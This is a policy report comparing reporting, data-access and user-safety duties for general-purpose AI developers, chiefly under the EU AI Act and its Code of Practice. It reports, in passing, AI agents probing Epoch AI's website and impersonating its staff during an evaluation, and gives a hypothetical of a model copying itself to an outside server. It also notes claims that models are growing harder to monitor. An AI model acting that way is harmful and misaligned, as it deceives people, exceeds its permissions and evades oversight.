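# Reporting, data-access and user-safety duties for developers of general-purpose AI: the laws compared

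## What governments ask of the companies that build general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union, China and several US states have enacted laws that set duties for the companies that develop these models, and the number of such laws is growing. Some provisions require a company to tell the government about incidents or about what a new model can do. Others let officials read the company's documents or test its models, and some protect the people who use the finished products. The laws differ in which companies they cover, what counts as an incident and how soon a report is due.

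### From the developer to the user

The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The same model can draft a contract, translate a leaflet and write software, whereas a spam filter does one job. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. The Commission allows for exceptions, so a model that meets these criteria may not qualify, and one that doesn't meet them may.

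An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and somebody has to build an interface for it before the public can use it. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the developer may do this itself, or a "downstream provider" may build a product on another company's model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and also sells other firms access to the models behind it. A pupil's question to a homework app may therefore pass through the app company to a developer the pupil has never heard of. The AI Act calls that developer a "provider". A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and most adaptations use far less.

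The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, the app company knows its customers, and the user knows what went wrong. Users tend to complain to the company they deal with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll about consumer products in general, in which people with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If AI follows the same pattern, a regulator that relies on the public to report problems will receive very few reports.

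Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct what the developer knows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a curve showing how well the company's models compress text after the first stage of training, and remarked that labs "rarely share this kind of data". Volunteers maintain public databases of AI incidents, but Wei and Heim find that the entries often lack the information needed to work out why a failure happened. A government that wants this information has to get most of it from the developer.

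### Three families of duty

Reporting duties require a company to send information to a government without being asked. The report may describe an incident, a model's capabilities or the company's own assessment of the risks. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model reaches, or will reach, the threshold for the most capable models must notify the Commission within two weeks at the latest, even if nothing has gone wrong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found incident reporting in many of them, with deadlines that vary widely.

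Data-access duties require a company to open its files, its logs (running records of what a system did) or the model itself when officials ask. Providers in the EU must keep technical documentation on a model's design, training process, data and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, on request. Access to the model goes further than access to documents, because officials can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's account of its results.

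User-safety duties concern the product and its users. They may require a company to check a user's age, to respond in a set way when someone writes about suicide, or to warn users that they are talking to a machine. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI imposes a modest duty of this kind, requiring companies that offer such services to give users a channel for reporting problems. These duties apply most naturally to whoever runs the product. For now that is usually the model developer, though Wei and Heim expect more intermediaries that combine models from several developers.

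These types of duty overlap in practice. A complaints channel protects users who complain, and their complaints also alert the company to incidents it may have to report.

### Training compute as a threshold

Few legislators want to impose the heaviest duties on every start-up with a model, so they need a way to pick out the developers that matter most. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. (CSIS glosses FLOPs as operations "per second", but that is a measure of chip speed, not training compute.) The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page refers to "the cumulative amount of computation" used in training, and sets the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, at 10^25 FLOPs. The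 US state laws on frontier developers start at 10^26.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. A data centre that performs 10^19 useful operations every second would reach the European threshold in 10^6 seconds, which is between eleven and twelve days, and the American threshold in 10^7 seconds, which is nearly four months.

Real models show the same gap. The estimates below come from the research group Epoch AI. The last comes via Our World in Data, which describes it as the highest on record.

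| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 94 | 9.4 |

Training GPT-4 took twice the computation set as the European threshold and about a fifth of the American one. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it takes about 19 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two thresholds.

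The case for counting operations is mostly practical. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to score better on standard tests. A developer can also work out the number before the model is finished and can be tested.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, doubts that training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, measure of a model's risk. One reason for doubt, given in *Beyond Training* (2026), is that developers can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. In the paper's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts, which would put the second model below both thresholds.

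Some models close to the front of the field apparently fall below the American threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, including later stages of training. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. The European rule partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

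*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU and US rules have relied on compute figures the companies report themselves, and that no government has built an independent technical means of checking them. Outside estimates are a weak substitute. About half of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, many of them among the newest. When Epoch AI infers the figure from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 put it at 6.4 × 10^25, while CSIS, drawing on Epoch AI's data in May 2026, counted it above 10^26.

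### From hazard to harm

Laws also differ in how early they require a company to report. Wei and Heim, borrowing from the study of industrial accidents, divide the path to an accident into stages. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm. It becomes a hazardous situation once the system is in an environment where the harm could occur. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did.

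Suppose testers discover that a model can write working attack software. That ability is the hazard. The developer releases the model to the public anyway, which creates the hazardous situation. A criminal then uses it to attack a hospital's network, but the attack fails because the hospital happened to update its software the night before. This is a near miss. If the update had come a day later, the wards would have lost their records, which would be a harm event to report.

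Wei and Heim use the word "incident" only for near misses and harm events. As of July 2025, they found no agreed definition of an AI incident, and the one proposed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, differs from theirs.

The reporting duties attach to different points on this path. A company that tells a government what its model can do is reporting a hazard. The EU's two-week notice comes earlier still, since it depends on a count of operations rather than a finding of danger. The Act's duty to report serious incidents begins only after an event has led to death, serious damage or a similar harm. A law with duties only at the two ends of the path would leave out near misses, which in other fields provide most of the incidents to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another medical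 estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody has established comparable ratios for AI, and Wei and Heim's argument depends on the rates being similar. If they are even roughly similar, a regulator that receives reports only of serious harm will learn of a small share of incidents, and only after the harm has occurred.

Some near misses become public. In October 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an outside safety evaluation. Epoch AI published the incident report itself and lists it on its *Our latest work* page. According to that page, the agents reached no private data.

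### Learning and accountability

A government may want incident reports so that companies and regulators can learn what went wrong and change their products or procedures to prevent it from happening again. It may also use them to hold companies accountable for harm they have caused, through penalties or compulsory corrections, and to deter others from carelessness.

One reporting system could in principle serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim find that few do, because the two purposes often call for opposite choices. Suppose an engineer notices that a model came close to helping with something dangerous. If the report goes to an agency that can fine the company, the company's lawyers will want it short, late and vague, and if the law does not strictly require it, they may prefer that nobody writes it. A system for learning therefore tends to promise that candid reports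 will not lead to punishment. It accepts reports of small failures, and it often hides the reporter's identity or sends the report to a body with no power to punish. Accountability instead requires compulsory reports of serious harm from companies that the regulator can identify, investigate and penalise.

Experience in other fields lends some support to each. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court proceedings. On the other side, a study of US rules requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general found 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting made firms more careful. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one system, such as a protected voluntary channel for companies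 alongside a public one that can lead to an audit.

### Safety incidents and security incidents

Safety incidents and security incidents can both lead to an incident report, but they call for different handling. In a safety incident, the AI system harms people, property or the environment, or nearly does. In a security incident, an outsider exploits a weakness in the AI system, for example to steal the numbers that make up the model.

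The difference affects who should see the report. Other developers need the details of a safety hazard because their own models may share it. Details of a security flaw are also useful to attackers, at least until the company has fixed it. Engineers can often patch a security flaw, whereas harmful behaviour in a model appears only some of the time and is harder to remove from the model itself.

Many incidents involve both safety and security. A user may bypass a model's safeguards through prompting, which is an attack on the model, and then use its output to damage someone's property. The episode at Epoch AI is confusing for a different reason. Anyone guarding the website would have logged an attempted break-in, but it counts as a safety incident under Wei and Heim's definitions because AI agents did the probing and the target was someone else's computer. Wei and Heim leave open whether governments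 should run separate reporting systems for safety and security incidents or a single system that sorts reports as they arrive.

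## The European Union: what model providers must report

In the European Union, a provider reports both safety and security incidents to the AI Office, whether its model contributed to someone's death or thieves copied the model from its servers. Incident reports come late in a longer series of duties, and most of the others apply even when no incident has occurred.

Article 53 of the AI Act sets duties on documentation, copyright and training data for every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including reporting serious incidents. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to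 comply (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

The Act states these duties briefly, and most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts drafted the Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Act's deadlines apply to every provider it covers, but companies choose whether to sign the Code, and only signatories have promised to meet its deadlines.

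### Notice to the Commission

A provider's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks run from the day the model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers usually set the computing budget before a large training run, so the two weeks can start before training does.

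The provider may argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the extra duties apply. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model after discovering it independently or receiving an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait six months and present new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

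Signatories of the Code also promise to write a Safety and Security Framework, the EU's version of a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The company must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. A developer that notifies the Commission on 1 March therefore has until 29 March, or earlier if it plans to release the model before 12 April. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

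### Documentation and training data

Article 53 requires technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build products on the model, which need to know what the model can and cannot do. Under the Code, signatories must normally answer a request from one of these companies within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories must also keep the documents up to date and preserve them for at least ten years after the model's release. The Act exempts most free, open-source models from this documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

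Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. According to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025), the template covers sources including public datasets, privately licensed archives and material scraped from the internet. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

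### Safety and security reports

The AI Office gets its fullest account of a model's capabilities through the Code. Signatories promise to write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, though one report may cover several closely related models. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also describe its tests, its safeguards and their limitations, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

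Along with the company's conclusions, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Signatories must also describe developments that could change the wider picture of risk. The Code's examples include a new way of improving capabilities and a model whose written-out reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

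The company must submit the report by the day it releases the model. It may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but in that case it must supply an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release. This commitment does not require the AI Office's approval before release, so officials may find weaknesses in the company's reasoning when the public is already using the model.

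For its most capable models, a company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month. It must also update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A near miss can trigger this update, but only if the company decides that it weakened the original argument. The Code does not separately require companies to report near misses, so these updates are the main way the AI Office would learn of one. Signatories publish summaries of the reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

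### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the Code, in the text that the European Commission published, sets four time limits for the first report.

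| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An AI agent wrecks a water company's pumps beyond repair |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Intruders copy the weights, or the model copies itself to an outside server |
| Death of a person | 10 days | A patient dies after following a chatbot's advice on dosage |
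| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | A user has a severe mental breakdown after weeks of conversation with a chatbot |

Providers have five times as long to report a death as to report a broken water supply, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. A plausible reason is that other operators can act on an early warning about infrastructure, while it takes longer to find out whether a chatbot had any part in a death.

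None of the limits is 72 hours, although some accounts of the Act give that figure for model providers. The figure may come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives companies 72 hours to notify the authorities of a personal data breach.

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If the patient dies in January and the provider learns of the chatbot's advice in June, the ten days begin in June. The provider must report even a suspected connection if it is reasonably likely. But the Code doesn't explain when a suspicion becomes awareness, and it allows for exceptional circumstances, so a company that reports late has some room to defend the delay.

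Signatories also promise to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident, either to the signatory or to the authorities. That should help some complaints reach the model provider or the authorities instead of stopping at the company that runs the app.

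The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know something, it says so. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. By then the company must have analysed the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

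Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that intruders have copied its model's weights. Its first report is due by 6 March. If it files on that day, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due 60 days later, by 9 July. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer therefore has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin. It must keep its records for at least five years.

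Signatories to the Code have promised to report stolen weights within five days, but it is less certain whether the Act itself requires a report before the thieves have harmed anyone. The Act's list of serious incidents covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but not cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence. A lawyer could still argue that the theft is serious harm to property.

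On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, with the stated aim of making reporting more consistent and transparent. The template's fields follow the list in the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The law firm act legal remarks in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template lacks a field one would expect, showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The theft in the example would produce four reports, and an official would have to work out the stage of each from its contents.

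Signatories and the Commission agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This principle is meant to encourage candour, but it is not a safe harbour, because the AI Office both receives the reports and can seek fines. act legal leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

### Article 73 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 73 of the Act contains a separate incident-reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, which are products with a sensitive use, such as software that screens job applicants or controls access to essential services. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that providers of these systems have two, ten or fifteen days to report, depending on the harm. These deadlines resemble the Code's, which helps explain why many accounts confuse this rule with the one for models. But Article 73 has no five-day category for cybersecurity breaches, its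 deadlines legally bind every provider it covers, and reports normally go to national market surveillance authorities. Draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

One event can fall under both rules. A software firm might build a recruitment tool on another company's model and then discover that the tool has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. The firm would report to the national authority under Article 73. The model's developer might also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55, if its model carries systemic risk and helped cause the discrimination.

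For now, only the developer's duty is in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The duty to report incidents with these systems now starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank. Older pages, including the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, still give August 2026.

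The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the threshold, the two-week notice and the reporting duties of model providers are unchanged. It did change who receives some reports under Article 73. A company that develops both the model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the national authority. The Omnibus also reworded the provision on codes of practice, so the Commission must now assess whether the codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. In its assessment, the Commission must take account of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

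### Who signed the Code

In August 2025, Euronews reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

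Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation. As of January 2026, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of the four companies was on the September list.

A company that does not sign the Code must still provide the notice, the documentation, the training-data summary and the incident reports, because the Act itself requires them. But it lacks a ready-made way to show that it has met these duties, so Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Meta must therefore report incidents "without undue delay", with no set number of days, although the AI Office may well judge its speed against the Code's limits.

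Samwald and colleagues state in the Code that adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", contrary to the Wikipedia article's claim that regulators will assume signatories comply. Only a harmonised European standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, would create a legal presumption of compliance. Signing may still have considerable practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

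### Too heavy or too vague

Industry has criticised the Code both for its burden and for its gaps. Meta objects to how burdensome the Code is. In *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the Code's obligations extensive and warns that they may conflict with the way companies already organise compliance. The firm also points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway, though closing that gap would require more rules.

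The Commission makes a reasonable case that the burden is limited. It argues that signing the Code reduces paperwork and gives a company more legal certainty than proving compliance by other means. Its *General FAQ* adds that the rules spare most developers an excessive burden, and the heaviest duties fall only on the few companies with models in the top tier. Small and medium-sized firms may give less detail in their Model Reports. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen describing the template for training data as "easy-to-use" when it appeared.

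The Commission's answer on vagueness is weaker. The incident template covers what a company should write once it has decided to report, and the Code sets the deadlines, but neither defines how serious an event must be to require a report. The draft guidance on Article 73 discusses what makes an incident serious and how to judge whether an AI system caused it. The Commission did not write this guidance for model providers, though they can draw on it.

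In September 2026, weeks after enforcement began, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If so, OpenAI may not have been required to file one.

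In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that another incident, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was reportable but that future ones may not be. This is partly because it is unclear whether the duty covers accidents during testing. An explanatory passage in the Act (European Union, 2024) refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", which favours a broad reading.

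Even when a signatory meets every deadline, its first report may arrive 15 days after it learns of its model's role in a serious incident, and it must first recognise the event as one. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* is therefore generous in describing these reports as giving regulators "real-time visibility" into changing risks. The AI Office has other sources, including a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

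The Commission can publish guidelines on what the Act means, and it bases its enforcement on them, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the Court rules on what counts as a serious incident, each provider has to decide for itself within days of the event, and the AI Office may later disagree.

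## The European Union: the AI Office's power to demand documents and model access

The AI Office doesn't have to accept a provider's judgement that an event is too minor to report. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, which includes the office, has had the power to demand a provider's documents, test its model, order it to change or withdraw the model, and fine it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate in sequence, although the Act allows some steps to be skipped.

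### Requests for documents

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must already keep under Articles 53 and 55. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) also lets it request "any additional information" it needs to check compliance. A company might therefore have to explain why it decided that an event was not a serious incident, even if it did not record its reasons at the time. The power covers every provider of a general-purpose model, including those whose models carry no systemic risk.

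The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before it sends a request. This formal conversation lets the office find out what exists and what it needs, but a company can't insist on having one. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if it gives proper reasons.

### Tests of the model

Under Article 92 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the AI Office can test a model itself if the company's documents don't show whether the company complies. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The office can then test the model even if it hasn't found the company's documents insufficient. The office must consult the AI Board before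 either kind of test.

According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Through a model's API, officials can send the model thousands of prompts and record its answers while it stays on the company's servers.

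Suppose a developer says its model refuses 99% of requests to write attack software. Officials could send their own requests through the API and count the refusals. They might not be able to tell from the answers alone whether the model was refusing or a separate filter was blocking its replies, but the source code might show which. The difference matters because a thief who copied the model could run it without the filter. Article 92 does not name model weights, so it is less clear whether officials could also demand a copy of them.

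The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Its request for model access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Here too, the office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

### Orders, commitments and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

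A company may be able to avoid such an order by offering commitments. If an evaluation finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, for example, the developer might offer in a structured dialogue to restrict that ability to vetted security firms. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Accepting commitments is quicker than litigation, but the result depends on how much the officials know when they accept them.

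The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

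These ceilings apply whether a company broke the Act's rules, supplied misleading information, refused access to its model or ignored a request under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but the official text has no such tier. The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. It must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's response before it decides. It must also take account of any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

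### Outside evaluators under the Code

Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model with systemic risk before its release. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

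The evaluators should receive enough access, information, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but as an example rather than a fixed minimum, so a company could argue that its own tests needed less. Signatories also promise a suitable number of independent evaluators free access after release. This access includes the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written-out reasoning.

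Under the Code, the company appoints the evaluators who test the model before release, whereas under Article 92 the AI Office chooses them. A company following the Code could therefore choose evaluators it expects to be lenient, though it must describe the tests in its Model Report. The Code's arrangement also helps the AI Office by having outside specialists test models that the office's own staff have no time to examine.

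### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggested. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

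Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking leading developers about their safety and security practices that week, and had also sent out many requests about copyright. The security questions went to a few developers, and the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies.

Some reports merged the two inquiries. For example, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training, which makes the security inquiry look much broader than it was. Mätzler's account supports treating the two inquiries separately, since only providers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions on Article 55.

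Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked developers how they prevent people, or other AI systems, from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. A company that had signed the Code would already have made promises on most of these points, so the questions tested whether it was keeping them.

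Euractiv linked the requests to a series of cybersecurity incidents at AI companies a few weeks earlier. According to Euronext, Commission officials told reporters in late July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before making their incidents public, and that more formal steps might follow.

Commissioner Virkkunen did not name the companies asked for information in August. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the two American companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

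The Commission's questions to these two companies became more specific in the autumn. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk reported in November that it had also asked, more broadly, about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a finding against either company.

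The incidents happened during testing, so any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers had already questioned whether the Act covers internal research. If they are right, the Commission may be able to ask about an incident but lack grounds for a fine.

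### Fifteen weeks to reach Mythos

The Commission was also trying to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the general public, so that officials could examine it. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, which makes it useful for both defending and attacking networks. For most of 2026, the Commission had no legal power to demand access.

OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to a new model. The EU had not yet decided which of its bodies would receive access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* listed the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital department as candidates. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that once the AI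 Office had its powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days Anthropic had agreed to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, its programme for letting selected organisations test the model before a wider release. But a source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the European side still had to set up a framework for secure access.

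American policy then stopped access to Mythos 5 on 12 June, on national security grounds. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* called this the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that, after a US export ban, Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to access, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported.

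ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, fifteen weeks after the planned trip to San Francisco and more than five weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that access came three months after the model's release to selected partners. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

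The Commission's spokesperson credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (quoted in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). That describes a negotiated agreement, not a demand under Article 92. The new powers may have strengthened the Commission's position, but a change in the American restrictions could explain the timing just as well.

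Article 92 might not have solved the problem in June even if it had been in force. It gives access for evaluating a model's risks or a company's compliance, which is narrower than letting a cybersecurity agency use the model to find flaws in European networks. The export ban would also have been an obstacle. A company facing a European fine for withholding a model and American penalties for sharing it may well prefer the European fine.

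### Staff, expertise and secrecy

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, that over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff slightly lower, at 36 in July. That is roughly one person for each company the Commission approached in August, although only some of those companies build models with systemic risk.

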